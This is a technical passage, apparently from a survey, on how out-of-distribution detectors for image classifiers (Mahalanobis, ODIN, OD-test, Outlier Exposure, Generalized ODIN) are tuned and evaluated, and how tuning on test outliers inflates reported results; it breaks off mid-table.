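Lee and colleagues found that on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, lower layers often separated ID images from TinyImageNet and LSUN better than the final features did. The best layer depends on the outliers, so they fitted the layer weights α_ℓ with logistic regression, a two-class classifier that estimates the probability that an image is in-distribution as 1/(1 + exp(−(b + Σ α_ℓ M_ℓ))). Training adjusts b and the weights to make this probability high for ID images and low for outliers. The training data came from a validation set of 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the outlier dataset used in the test, so this is same-dataset tuning.

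With L layers, the procedure sets L + 2 numbers: L weights, the constant b and ε. ODIN sets two. Lee and colleagues do not state L. A 34-layer ResNet has 16 residual blocks in four stages, so the procedure would set six numbers with one score per stage, or 18 with one per block. The constant b and the overall scale of the weights do not affect AUROC or FPR95, because they leave the ranking unchanged. 2,000 images are plenty for setting six or 18 numbers.

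The weights can still suit only one kind of outlier. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a detector uses two layers, and that we measure scores relative to the average ID image. Type A outliers score 1 higher than that average at the first layer and 4 lower at the second. Type B outliers score 4 lower at the first layer and the same at the second. If the scores vary equally and independently around these averages, a logistic regression trained on type A gives the layers weights in the ratio −1 to 4. Then the average ID image scores 0 and the average type A outlier scores −1 − 16 = −17, which separates them well. But the average type B outlier scores 4 + 0 = 4, so the detector ranks it as more normal than the average ID image. Equal weights would have given −3 for type A and −4 for type B, and detected both.

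ODIN's constants can also suit the wrong outliers, but ODIN has no weights that can turn a useful signal upside down.

### Where the improvement comes from

Lee and colleagues report how much each refinement improves detection for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the outliers. They measure this by TNR at 95% TPR, the share of outliers caught when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

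| Detector | TNR at 95% TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32.47 | 89.88 |
| ODIN | 86.55 | 96.65 |
| Mahalanobis, plain distance | 54.51 | 93.92 |
| with perturbation | 92.26 | 98.30 |
| with layer weights | 91.45 | 98.37 |
| with both | 96.42 | 99.14 |

The plain distance, which has nothing to tune on outliers, catches 22 points more of the outliers than MSP but 32 points fewer than ODIN. So the two refinements account for all of the full detector's lead over ODIN and about two-thirds of its lead over MSP. Either refinement alone provides most of the improvement.

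Some of the 42-point improvement may be real, since a perturbation or a combination of layers may help detect outliers in general. The table does not separate that benefit from the benefit of choosing the constants on SVHN. Separating them requires tuning the same refinements without SVHN.

### Tuning on adversarial images

Lee and colleagues criticised ODIN for needing a validation set of outliers, which they said is often impossible to obtain, but their main results use such a set for both detectors. In a second experiment, they replaced the outliers in the validation set with adversarial versions of ID images, made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM takes the same kind of step as ODIN's perturbation, but in the direction that increases the classifier's error. It lowered the CIFAR-10 ResNet's accuracy from 93.7% to 24.0%.

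The table compares the two ways of tuning on all 18 combinations. All figures are TNR at 95% TPR, in percent.

| Network and ID data | Outliers | MSP | ODIN, outliers | ODIN, FGSM | Mahalanobis, outliers | Mahalanobis, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 40.2 | 86.2 | 70.5 | 90.8 | 89.6 |
| | TinyImageNet | 58.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| | LSUN | 66.6 | 96.2 | 92.9 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
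| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 26.7 | 70.6 | 39.8 | 82.5 | 62.2 |
| | TinyImageNet | 17.6 | 42.6 | 43.2 | 86.6 | 87.2 |
| | LSUN | 16.7 | 41.2 | 42.1 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 69.3 | 71.7 | 69.3 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| | TinyImageNet | 79.8 | 84.1 | 79.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| | LSUN | 77.1 | 81.1 | 77.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 32.5 | 86.6 | 40.3 | 96.4 | 75.8 |
| | TinyImageNet | 44.7 | 72.5 | 69.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 |
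| | LSUN | 45.4 | 73.8 | 70.0 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 20.3 | 62.7 | 12.2 | 91.9 | 41.9 |
| | TinyImageNet | 20.4 | 49.2 | 33.5 | 90.9 | 70.3 |
| | LSUN | 18.8 | 45.6 | 31.6 | 90.9 | 56.6 |
| ResNet, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 78.3 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 98.4 | 94.1 |
| | TinyImageNet | 79.0 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| | LSUN | 74.3 | 77.3 | 76.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Average | | 48.1 | 72.0 | 60.9 | 94.7 | 86.2 |

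When tuned on FGSM images instead of real outliers, the Mahalanobis detector loses an average of 8.5 points, or 18% of its gain over MSP. ODIN loses 11.1 points, or 47% of a smaller gain. The Mahalanobis detector has more fitted parameters than ODIN, but in this experiment it depended less on real outliers, and it beat ODIN on every row when both used FGSM images.

The loss is uneven across the 18 combinations. Five of them account for 95% of it, and in the other 13 the detector loses at most 4.3 points. Three of the five are the tests of the CIFAR-100 ResNet, where the average falls from 91.2% to 56.3%. On that network, with LSUN as the outliers, the FGSM-tuned detector scores lower than MSP on another of the paper's metrics, the area under the precision-recall curve for ID images (70.3% against 77.6%).

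Lee and colleagues say that the hyperparameters can be tuned without outliers while maintaining performance, but this is wrong for the CIFAR-100 ResNet. They also say that their detector tuned this way outperforms ODIN tuned on real outliers, which is true on 15 of the 18 rows. The three exceptions all have SVHN as the outliers, and one is the combination used in the ablation. On that combination, the FGSM-tuned detector catches 75.8% of the outliers, so it keeps about half of the 42 points that the refinements added to the plain distance.

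When ODIN was tuned on FGSM images, it sometimes did no better than MSP. On the DenseNet trained on SVHN, its results were identical to MSP's, presumably because the search picked T = 1 and ε = 0, which reduces ODIN to MSP. On the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with SVHN as the outliers, it did worse than MSP.

### The reviewer's objection

In the paper's published reviews from NIPS 2018 (now NeurIPS), the second reviewer objected that researchers should run the whole evaluation as if they did not know what the outliers look like. With that knowledge, the reviewer wrote, the task is "just a typical toy problem of two class classification". The reviewer accepted that earlier papers had also used this knowledge but thought it was time to change the practice.

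The description fits this detector better than it fits ODIN, since a logistic regression trained on ID images and SVHN images is a two-class classifier. But the classifier is very restricted because its only inputs are a few distance scores. It can learn which layers distinguish SVHN images from ID images, but not what a house number looks like.

The same reviewer credited the paper for the FGSM experiment, said that performance fell only a little, and asked for these results to be more prominent. The drop is small in most rows of the table, but hardly so for the CIFAR-100 ResNet. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer still wanted more analysis and better-controlled experiments. The third reviewer asked whether the gain came from the distance, the use of the network's features, the combination of layers or the logistic regression.

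FGSM images are a mild test of the objection because they are not a rival kind of real outlier. Kamoi and Kobayashi supplied the harsher test. Using code by Lee and colleagues, they tuned the detector on SVHN and then tested it on TinyImageNet and LSUN. The table gives AUROC in percent and adds the MSP and FGSM results from the 2018 paper. (ODIN's same-dataset results are identical in the two papers, so the networks are almost certainly the same.)

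| Network and ID data | Test outliers | MSP | Tuned on test outliers | Tuned on FGSM | Tuned on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 94.1 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| | LSUN | 95.4 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 71.7 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 71.9 |
| | LSUN | 70.8 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 68.8 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 91.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 87.8 |
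| | LSUN | 91.0 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 86.1 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 77.2 | 98.2 | 87.9 | 58.4 |
| | LSUN | 75.8 | 98.2 | 82.3 | 43.4 |
| Average | | 83.4 | 98.7 | 95.2 | 76.4 |

Tuning on SVHN lowers performance by 22 points on average, more than the detector's 15-point gain over MSP. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the AUROC for LSUN falls below chance, which means the detector ranks LSUN's pictures of scenes as more typical of CIFAR-100 than CIFAR-100's own test images. A negative weight may be the cause, as in the invented example, but this is a guess because Kamoi and Kobayashi do not publish the fitted weights.

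Fitting the layer weights to FGSM images gave better results than fitting them to SVHN on every row of this table. A user with real but unrepresentative outliers would have done better to use FGSM images instead.

SVHN may be an especially poor choice for tuning. On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, tuning on SVHN and testing on TinyImageNet or LSUN lost 26 and 29 points compared with tuning on the test outliers. Tuning on TinyImageNet or LSUN and testing on SVHN lost only about 5 points, giving 91.6% and 92.0% compared with 97.1% for tuning on SVHN itself. For networks trained on SVHN, tuning on CIFAR-10 and testing on TinyImageNet or LSUN lost almost nothing, because those outliers are so easy to detect that nearly any weights work.

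ODIN's average over the same eight rows also fell in this test, from 91.2% to 74.0%, a much larger loss than in the tables Liang and colleagues published. Their seven outlier datasets included no house numbers, and they searched values of ε only up to 0.004, while Kamoi and Kobayashi searched up to 0.2. ODIN's good transfer in the earlier tables therefore depended partly on which datasets and settings were available.

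### From many layers to one

Later researchers mostly solved the problem by removing the layer weights. Tajwar et al. and *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) both dropped the fitted combination because fitting it requires outliers. *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis* (2021) replaced the distance with a measure of local density, which removed the perturbation but kept the weights, except in a version that uses only the last layer. Müller and Hein wrote in *Mahalanobis++* (2025) that the field had moved to using only pre-logit features.

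The use of the name "Mahalanobis" has also changed. Müller and Hein call the Mahalanobis distance a hyperparameter-free detector and credit it to Lee and colleagues, and *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes the 2018 method as fitting Gaussians to penultimate features. Both descriptions match the plain distance, which caught 54.5% of SVHN in the ablation, rather than the detector that caught 96.4%. "Mahalanobis" results from 2018 and 2025 may therefore come from different detectors.

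The single-layer version is still useful. In the comparison by Tajwar and colleagues, it had a higher AUROC than MSP on 14 of 16 pairs of ID and outlier datasets, both with and without tuning on outliers. It beat ODIN on 12 pairs when neither detector was tuned on outliers and on 11 when both were. But with only 10% of the training data, the untuned version beat MSP on just seven pairs. They attribute this to a covariance matrix being hard to estimate from few images.

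The plain Mahalanobis distance also has a weakness on near-OOD data. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports that it got an AUROC of 74.9% on a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, below MSP's 80.1%. The outliers stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance but looked like ID images in the rest, so the remaining directions added noise to the distance. Kamoi and Kobayashi found almost the reverse for SVHN, where the low-variance directions were the useful ones.

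One could keep only the useful directions, but their number would be a new constant to tune on outliers. Ren and colleagues instead proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts a background distance:

RMD_k(x) = MD_k(x) − MD_0(x)

MD_k is the squared distance to class k, and MD_0 is the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all training images regardless of class. Subtracting MD_0 from MD_k nearly cancels the contribution of directions that do not distinguish the classes. This formula has no constant to tune, and it raised AUROC to 81.0%. The older approach reached only 79.7%, even when Ren and colleagues tried every possible number of directions and kept the best result on the test outliers.

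The relative distance isn't always better. After fine-tuning a large pre-trained network on CIFAR-100, Ren and colleagues got 94.4% with the plain distance and 93.1% with the relative one. Results can also depend on when training stops, which the formula doesn't specify. In their experiment on bacterial DNA, the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 66.2% after 50,000 training steps to 53.1% after 500,000, even though the classifier had become more accurate. Picking the stopping point by its result on outliers would be tuning on them. Ren and colleagues used the network from the end of training, where the relative distance reached 69.0%.

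Müller and Hein studied why the plain distance works well on some ImageNet networks and poorly on others. On SwinV2-B, an accurate network, the plain distance had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, an outlier dataset cleaned of ImageNet classes. Feature vectors varied in length far more than a shared Gaussian model allows, and images with short vectors got small distances whether or not they were outliers. Their method, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. This lowered FPR95 on NINCO to 31.3%.

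Over 44 ImageNet networks and five outlier datasets, the average FPR95 was 52.7% for MSP, 42.5% for the plain distance and 34.9% for Mahalanobis++. Mahalanobis++ improved on the plain distance for 41 of the 44 networks. It has no constant that is set separately for each outlier dataset, so none of this improvement can come from tuning on the test outliers. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) also lists the score as having no hyperparameters.

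Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, replaced the choice of whether to normalise with an adjustable constant, β. They divide each feature vector by its length raised to the power β, so β = 0 gives the plain distance and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The best β varied widely between networks and between outlier datasets, so it is an obvious candidate for same-dataset tuning, but they choose it for each network from ID data, using two measurements of how the features are spread out, and keep it fixed for all outlier datasets.

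On 12 networks, the average FPR95 was 37.2% for β = 0, 36.0% for β = 1 and 35.3% for the chosen values. The gain is small, but the rule avoids some poor choices of β. On one vision transformer, normalising raised FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7%, while the chosen β kept it at 35.8%. Outliers did influence the rule's design, since Janiak and colleagues identified the two measurements by checking which properties of the features were associated with good detection on the same five outlier datasets.

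## OD-test: tuning on one outlier dataset and testing on another

When Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned the Mahalanobis detector on SVHN and tested it on TinyImageNet and LSUN, they checked two detectors on a handful of datasets. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, had already turned the same idea into a general protocol called OD-test and run 34 variants of 13 kinds of detector through it. (The paper is the first version of their 2019 *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*.)

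### The argument from unknown outliers

The average error of a model h on m test examples, (1/m) Σ ℓ(h(x_i), y_i), estimates its future error if the future examples come from the same distribution as the test examples. This condition fails almost by definition for outliers, since they can be anything from outside the source distribution. A low error on one set of outliers therefore does not by itself estimate the error on another set.

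Developers also can't restrict which inputs reach a deployed system. Shafaei and colleagues give the example of a phone assistant that understands English and turns speech in any other language into an unrelated English sentence. Its developers don't have a representative sample of everything people might say to it.

The last premise is that a detector can overfit its tuning set. A detector with a threshold is a two-class classifier, and many different boundaries separate CIFAR-10 from a dataset such as house numbers. Some enclose the CIFAR-10 images tightly and would exclude most other images too, while others separate the two datasets but could put images from elsewhere on either side. Finding out which kind a detector has learned requires testing it on a third dataset.

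This premise holds more strongly for some detectors than for others. A detector with two constants can fit its tuning set much less closely than a neural network can, and ODIN's constants transferred well among the seven outlier datasets that Liang and colleagues used. The first premise also counts against the proposed remedy. The third dataset is one more collection that somebody happened to make, so a good score on it doesn't guarantee a good score on a fourth. For that reason, the 2019 title's description of the evaluation as "less biased" is about right.

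### One triplet, step by step

OD-test uses a source dataset (the ID data), a validation dataset of outliers for tuning, and a target dataset of different outliers for testing. For example, a test of MSP could use MNIST as the source, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) for validation, and notMNIST as the target.

1. Train a network on 50,000 MNIST images to recognise digits. MSP now gives every image a score, but it has no threshold yet.
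2. Run another 10,000 digits and an equal number of clothing pictures through the network. Choose the threshold that sorts the most of them correctly into ID images and outliers.
3. Keep that threshold, apply it to the 10,000 test digits and an equal number of notMNIST letters, and record the accuracy.

The procedure then repeats step 3 with every other compatible outlier dataset as the target, and starts again with the next validation dataset. The detector's result is its average accuracy over all these combinations. For ODIN, step 2 also includes a grid search for temperature and perturbation size over the range Liang and colleagues suggested. Using FashionMNIST in step 3 as well would give the older kind of evaluation, which tunes and tests on the same outlier dataset.

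Shafaei and colleagues chose accuracy over AUROC and FPR95 because papers tended to report several metrics in large tables and claim a record on one of them. With equal numbers of ID images and outliers, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and results from different datasets can be averaged.

But accuracy can be low because the detector scores inputs badly or because its threshold is in the wrong place. Suppose (with invented numbers) that digits score 0.999, clothing scores 0.80 and letters score 0.97. Any threshold between 0.80 and 0.999 separates digits from clothing perfectly, so step 2 might set the threshold at 0.90. The detector then accepts every letter, and its accuracy on the target is 50%, no better than guessing. Its AUROC is still 100%, because every digit scores higher than every letter.

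MSP's only constant is the threshold, so tuning on the wrong outliers can only harm it by misplacing that threshold. ODIN's temperature and perturbation also affect how it ranks inputs, so tuning on the wrong outliers can worsen its ranking as well as its threshold. Average accuracy doesn't separate the two effects.

A user can set a detector's threshold from ID data alone, as FPR95 does, so the need for a threshold is not a strong reason for the choice. In the example, a threshold that accepted 95% of the digits would have rejected all the letters. *Supplementary Material to "Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Cosine Similarity"* (2020) reruns this kind of evaluation and reports both AUROC and accuracy at the 95% threshold, which separates the two errors.

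### Pairs against triplets

The six source datasets were MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and STL10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. Outliers for each source could come from the other five datasets, notMNIST, uniform noise or Gaussian noise. Shafaei and colleagues resized the outliers to fit each source and removed classes that appeared in both datasets, such as the nine that CIFAR-100 shares with TinyImageNet.

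This gave 46 pairs of source and outlier dataset for the older evaluation, and 308 triplets for OD-test. These counts are consistent with four sources having eight usable outlier datasets each and the other two having seven (4 × 8 + 2 × 7 = 46, and 4 × 56 + 2 × 42 = 308). The missing combination is probably CIFAR-10 with STL10, since their classes are nearly the same. Each outlier dataset has almost the same weight in both averages, so harder test images alone don't explain why a detector does worse on the triplets.

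Most of the detectors used a standard image network, either VGG-16 or ResNet-50. The detectors differed greatly in how much they could fit to the validation outliers.

| Detector | What it looks at | What the validation outliers determine |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | largest class probability | a threshold |
| PixelCNN++ | likelihood of the image under a generative model | a threshold |
| Autoencoder | error in reconstructing the image | a centre and a threshold |
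| ODIN | class probability after scaling and perturbation | T, ε and a threshold |
| Nearest neighbours | distances to the k closest training images | k weights and a constant |
| ScoreSVM | all the logits | one weight per class and a constant |
| Binary classifier | the pixels | a whole network |

The binary classifier is the extreme case. Shafaei and colleagues trained it directly to tell the source dataset from the validation dataset, and after a few passes through the data it separated the two almost perfectly. On a third dataset, its average accuracy was 68% with either network. The ID test images come from the same source as its training images, so it presumably still classified nearly all of them correctly. If so, an accuracy of 68% means that it detected only about 36% of the new outliers.

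Nobody had proposed this classifier as a serious detector. It shows that the older evaluation can give a nearly perfect score to something close to useless, but not that the published detectors were useless. Shafaei and colleagues conclude that earlier assessments of those detectors may have been too optimistic. Their 2019 poster adds that the older evaluation can also be misleading about which method is best. A misleading ranking matters more to someone choosing a detector than a general drop in accuracy.

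ODIN, the leading detector at the time, did better than the others on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy on them was below 80%. The paper shows ODIN's results on pairs and triplets as bars without printed values, so it gives no exact figure for ODIN's inflation.

The headline result of Liang and colleagues, an FPR95 of 4.3%, corresponds to an accuracy of about 95% on balanced data. That is 15 points or more above the OD-test average of 80%, but the difference isn't all inflation. The headline result comes from a favourable network and an easy outlier dataset, whereas the OD-test average includes other networks, similar pairs such as CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and thresholds chosen on different outliers from the ones tested.

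Detection results also depended on the network. MSP, ScoreSVM and ODIN all did better on average with VGG-16 than with ResNet-50, even though ResNet-50 was the better classifier on average. ODIN was less sensitive to the choice. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, tested versions of ResNet-101 and ResNet-110 and found that detection results were unstable even between variations of a single type of network.

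Some of the poor results had nothing to do with tuning. PixelCNN++, which estimates how likely an image is under a model of the training data, had surprisingly low accuracy and in some settings did worse than guessing. Shafaei and colleagues suspect that its estimates are unreliable far from the training data. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained the same kind of model on CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 100% against Gaussian noise but 15.8% against SVHN. No choice of threshold can fix the SVHN result, because the model generally gave house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's own photographs.

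### What is in the pool

The 308 triplets all come from the same nine sources of images, so an average over them is less thorough than it looks. Two of the nine are noise, which Shafaei and colleagues expect to be easier to separate from photographs than, for example, a new breed of dog. By the count above, noise is the target in 80 triplets, about a quarter. In 12 of those, the other kind of noise is used for validation, which is hardly a test on unfamiliar outliers. The nine also leave out SVHN, the dataset of house numbers that lowered the Mahalanobis detector's performance the most when used for tuning. Adding SVHN or removing the noise could change every average, and perhaps the ranking.

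The paper's breakdown by source shows how much the pool matters. An autoencoder was almost perfect with MNIST as the source but much worse on complex images. Nearest neighbours, which compare raw pixels, matched or beat the other methods on the small greyscale datasets but did little better than guessing on the large colour ones. A pool with more digits and fewer photographs would have made these simple methods look excellent. Nearly every method did much worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although the two datasets have the same image size and number of images. Shafaei and colleagues concluded that the number of classes affected accuracy more than image size did.

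The error bars don't account for this. They show the spread over the triplets, but triplets that share a source also share training data and usually a network, so the 308 results contain far less information than 308 independent results would. The datasets also weren't chosen at random, so it isn't clear what population the average represents.

Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured a related problem in a different kind of test, which uses some classes of a dataset as ID data and the rest as outliers. Researchers usually average over at most five such splits, although ImageNet allows about 5 × 10²⁹⁰ ways to pick 600 known classes out of 1,000. Kirchheim and colleagues ran 1,000 splits per dataset, repeatedly drew five of them at random, and recorded which method had the best average. ODIN was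 usually the most frequent winner, but plain temperature scaling and OpenMax, a replacement for softmax with an extra "unknown" class, each had a substantial chance of coming first.

The training run also varied across their splits, so this isn't a direct estimate of the uncertainty in OD-test. It still suggests treating small differences between detectors as noise, even after cross-dataset tuning. The drop to 68% is too large to explain as noise.

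### Outlier Exposure and its validation outliers

OD-test still requires real outliers for tuning. The paper includes a version that skips step 2, for detectors that don't need outliers, but Shafaei and colleagues didn't evaluate any such detector. They used a validation dataset to set the threshold even for MSP. So OD-test measures how well a detector works when the outliers it is tuned on differ from those it is tested on, and a user who could avoid such tuning might do better.

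Hendrycks and colleagues took another route in the same year. Their method, Outlier Exposure, uses far more outlier images than ODIN or the Mahalanobis detector, because it trains the classifier itself on them, but it keeps them apart from the test outliers. The training minimises

−log f_y(x) + λ · H(U; f(x′))

averaged over ID images x with correct class y and training outliers x′. Here f_y(x) is the probability of the correct class, and H(U; f(x′)) is the cross-entropy between equal probabilities for all classes and the network's output. It is smallest when the network divides its probability evenly, so the network learns to be unsure about outliers. The detector is then ordinary MSP. The constant λ determines how much this lesson counts relative to classification.

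Hendrycks and colleagues used three separate groups of outliers. For networks trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, they took the training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures from the web, and removed every image that also appears in the CIFAR datasets. For networks trained on TinyImageNet or Places365 (photographs of scenes), they used ImageNet-22K, a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, and removed the images of the standard 1,000-class version.

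The validation outliers, used for choosing λ, were artificial. One kind was uniform noise. Hendrycks and colleagues made the others by damaging ID images:

- the pixel-by-pixel arithmetic mean of two images
- the geometric mean of two images
- a jigsaw of 16 equal patches in shuffled order
- speckle noise
- shifted and reordered colour channels
- inversion of some or all colour channels

Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ = 0.5 for all image experiments early in their work, and also required that this value have a negligible effect on classification accuracy. They did not use the test outliers to choose it, and they tested a single network per ID dataset on all of those outliers. They pointed out that their results were therefore not directly comparable with those of Liang and colleagues, who had tuned for each outlier dataset.

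The next table gives their results for the two CIFAR networks. FPR95 here has its other meaning, the percentage of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers. The last row is calculated from the rows above it.

| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, MSP | CIFAR-10, with Outlier Exposure | CIFAR-100, MSP | CIFAR-100, with Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 14.4 | 0.7 | 54.3 | 12.1 |
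| Rademacher noise (two pixel values) | 47.6 | 0.5 | 39.0 | 17.1 |
| Artificial blobs | 16.2 | 0.6 | 58.0 | 12.1 |
| Textures | 42.8 | 12.2 | 71.5 | 54.4 |
| SVHN | 28.8 | 4.8 | 69.3 | 42.9 |
| Places365 | 47.5 | 17.3 | 70.4 | 49.8 |
| LSUN | 38.7 | 12.1 | 74.0 | 57.5 |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 43.5 | 28.0 | 64.9 | 62.1 |
| Average | 34.9 | 9.5 | 62.7 | 38.5 |
| Average without noise and blobs | 40.3 | 14.9 | 70.0 | 53.3 |

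The average improvement also depends on which test datasets are included, at least for CIFAR-100, where leaving out the three artificial datasets reduces it from 24 points to 17. For CIFAR-10 it is about 25 points with or without them. Uniform noise was among the validation outliers, so the two kinds of test noise weren't completely new, although choosing one value of λ can't have leaked much about them.

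It is harder to tell how separate the training and test outliers were. Removing exact copies from a huge collection of web pictures doesn't remove the kinds of picture that the test contains, and 80 Million Tiny Images surely includes plenty of scenes like those in Places365 and LSUN. The CIFAR datasets are also labelled selections from that collection. But if this similarity fully explained the gains, the CIFAR-100 network should have become good at detecting CIFAR-10, and it improved by less than three points. An SVHN network trained with the web pictures also got better at detecting icons and emojis, which look nothing like most photographs, with its error rate falling from 11.4% to 0.3%.

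Shafaei and colleagues are right that some outliers will always be unlike anything in a validation dataset, however large it gets, but training on more varied outliers improved detection considerably. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with ten classes of CIFAR-100 as outliers, the average area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5%. With 30 classes it was 85.1%, and further classes added little. The binary classifier in OD-test saw only one outlier dataset at a time, and it had no classification task to preserve, so its 68% isn't a limit on what training with outliers can do.

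The same paper informally measures how much an earlier method had gained from per-dataset tuning. In *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier together with a generator of artificial outliers, and tuned a new network for every test dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues ran their code with its default settings and used one network for all the test datasets. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 37.3%, worse than the 32.3% for plain MSP, although AUROC rose slightly, from 88.1% to 89.6%. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was almost the same (66.2% against 66.6%). The default settings may be poor, so the lost advantage may not have come entirely from tuning to each test dataset. But a user who didn't know the outliers in advance would have had little reason to prefer the method to MSP.

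Artificial outliers were good enough for choosing λ, but not for training. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy versions of ID images as the training outliers, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before.

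## Generalized ODIN and cosine similarity: detectors built to need no outliers

Two research groups soon built detectors that need no outliers for tuning, a kind that Shafaei and colleagues had not evaluated. Yen-Chang Hsu and colleagues presented one in *Generalized ODIN*. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2020) described the other in a 2019 preprint and then in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Cosine Similarity*. Both groups replace the classifier's last layer and retrain the network, and their replacement layers are almost the same. Both also tested ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector without tuning them on the test outliers.

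### A logit written as a ratio

A softmax classifier trained only on ID images estimates the probability of class y on the assumption that the image is ID. With d_in standing for "the image is ID", the rules of probability give

p(y | d_in, x) = p(y, d_in | x) / p(d_in | x)

Hsu and colleagues use an example to explain why classifiers are so confident about outliers. Suppose the numerator is 0.09 and the denominator is 0.1 for some outlier. Both are low, as they should be, but their ratio is 0.9.

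They give the last layer of the network the same structure. Each logit becomes a ratio:

f_i(x) = h_i(x) / g(x)

The numerator h_i(x) measures how well the image's features match class i. In the main version, DeConf-C, it is the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and a weight vector for that class. DeConf-I uses the ordinary inner product, and DeConf-E uses the negative squared distance. The denominator g(x) is one number between 0 and 1 for the whole image, which a small extra branch computes from the same features. Training uses the usual classification loss on ID images. At test time, the score is the largest h_i, and g is not used.

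Dividing every h_i by g has the same effect as dividing every logit by a temperature. ODIN uses one temperature for all images, whereas here the network learns to compute a separate one for each image. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a ten-class network gives a typical dog photograph a cosine of 0.8 for dog and 0 for every other class, with a g of 0.08. An unusual image has a top cosine of 0.5, again with 0 for the other classes, and a g of 0.05. Both images have a top logit of 10 and therefore a top softmax probability of 99.96%, so MSP can't separate them, even though their top cosines differ.

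Hsu and colleagues argue that training tends to produce this pattern. The loss falls if h rises for the correct class or if g falls. A typical training image easily reaches a high h, so g doesn't need to be small. An unusual image has a low h, which a small g can offset. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees this pattern, since the training data contains no outliers.

The cosine version needs the learned temperature, g. On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, the average AUROC over eight outlier datasets was 72.5% for MSP and 94.2% for DeConf-C without perturbation. With g fixed at 1, DeConf-C's average fell to 57.0%. A cosine can't exceed 1, so with g = 1, an image that matches one class perfectly and has a cosine of 0 with the other 99 gets a probability of 2.7% for that class, and the training loss stays high however good the features are.

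It is less clear that g estimates, as the derivation suggests, the probability that an image is ID. When Hsu and colleagues used DeConf-C's g as the score, AUROC on the six photographic outlier datasets was between 85% and 93% for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100 it was between 36% and 54%, which is about chance or worse, even though g is useful as a temperature on that network.

### Choosing the perturbation from ID images

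*Generalized ODIN* keeps ODIN's perturbation, but chooses its size by a rule that involves no outliers:

ε* = the ε that maximises Σ S(x̂), summed over ID validation images

Here x̂ is the perturbed image and S is the detector's score. Hsu and colleagues try six perturbation sizes from 0.0025 to 0.08. Because the grid is coarse, they suggest halving the selected size to avoid overshooting.

As in ODIN, the score rises roughly in proportion to ε until the step gets too large, so the rule finds approximately the largest step that still raises ID scores. The rule doesn't measure how the step affects outliers. Hsu and colleagues rely on the observation that ID scores usually rise more than outlier scores, and argue that a large rise for ID images should be enough to separate the two groups.

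Cropped LSUN was an exception for CIFAR-10 networks, because Liang and colleagues got the best results on it with no perturbation. The new rule can't choose that setting because its grid doesn't include zero.

With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the perturbation raised DeConf-C's average AUROC on the ResNet-34 from 94.2% to 96.2%. With CIFAR-10, it made almost no difference (97.9% without it and 97.8% with it). Most of the improvement over MSP therefore comes from the new layer.

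### ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector without outliers

Hsu and colleagues also applied their rule to the older detectors, fixing ODIN's temperature at 1,000 and giving every layer of the Mahalanobis detector a weight of 1. With these weights, layers with more features still have more influence on the sum, because a layer's average squared distance to the correct class mean, over the training images, equals its number of features.

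The table compares the results with those Lee and colleagues published in 2018 after tuning both detectors on the test outliers. All figures are TNR at 95% TPR, in percent, for a DenseNet. TinyImageNet and LSUN are the resized versions.

| ID data | Outliers | MSP, 2018 | MSP, re-run | ODIN, 2018 | ODIN, no outliers | Mahalanobis, 2018 | Mahalanobis, no outliers | DeConf-C |
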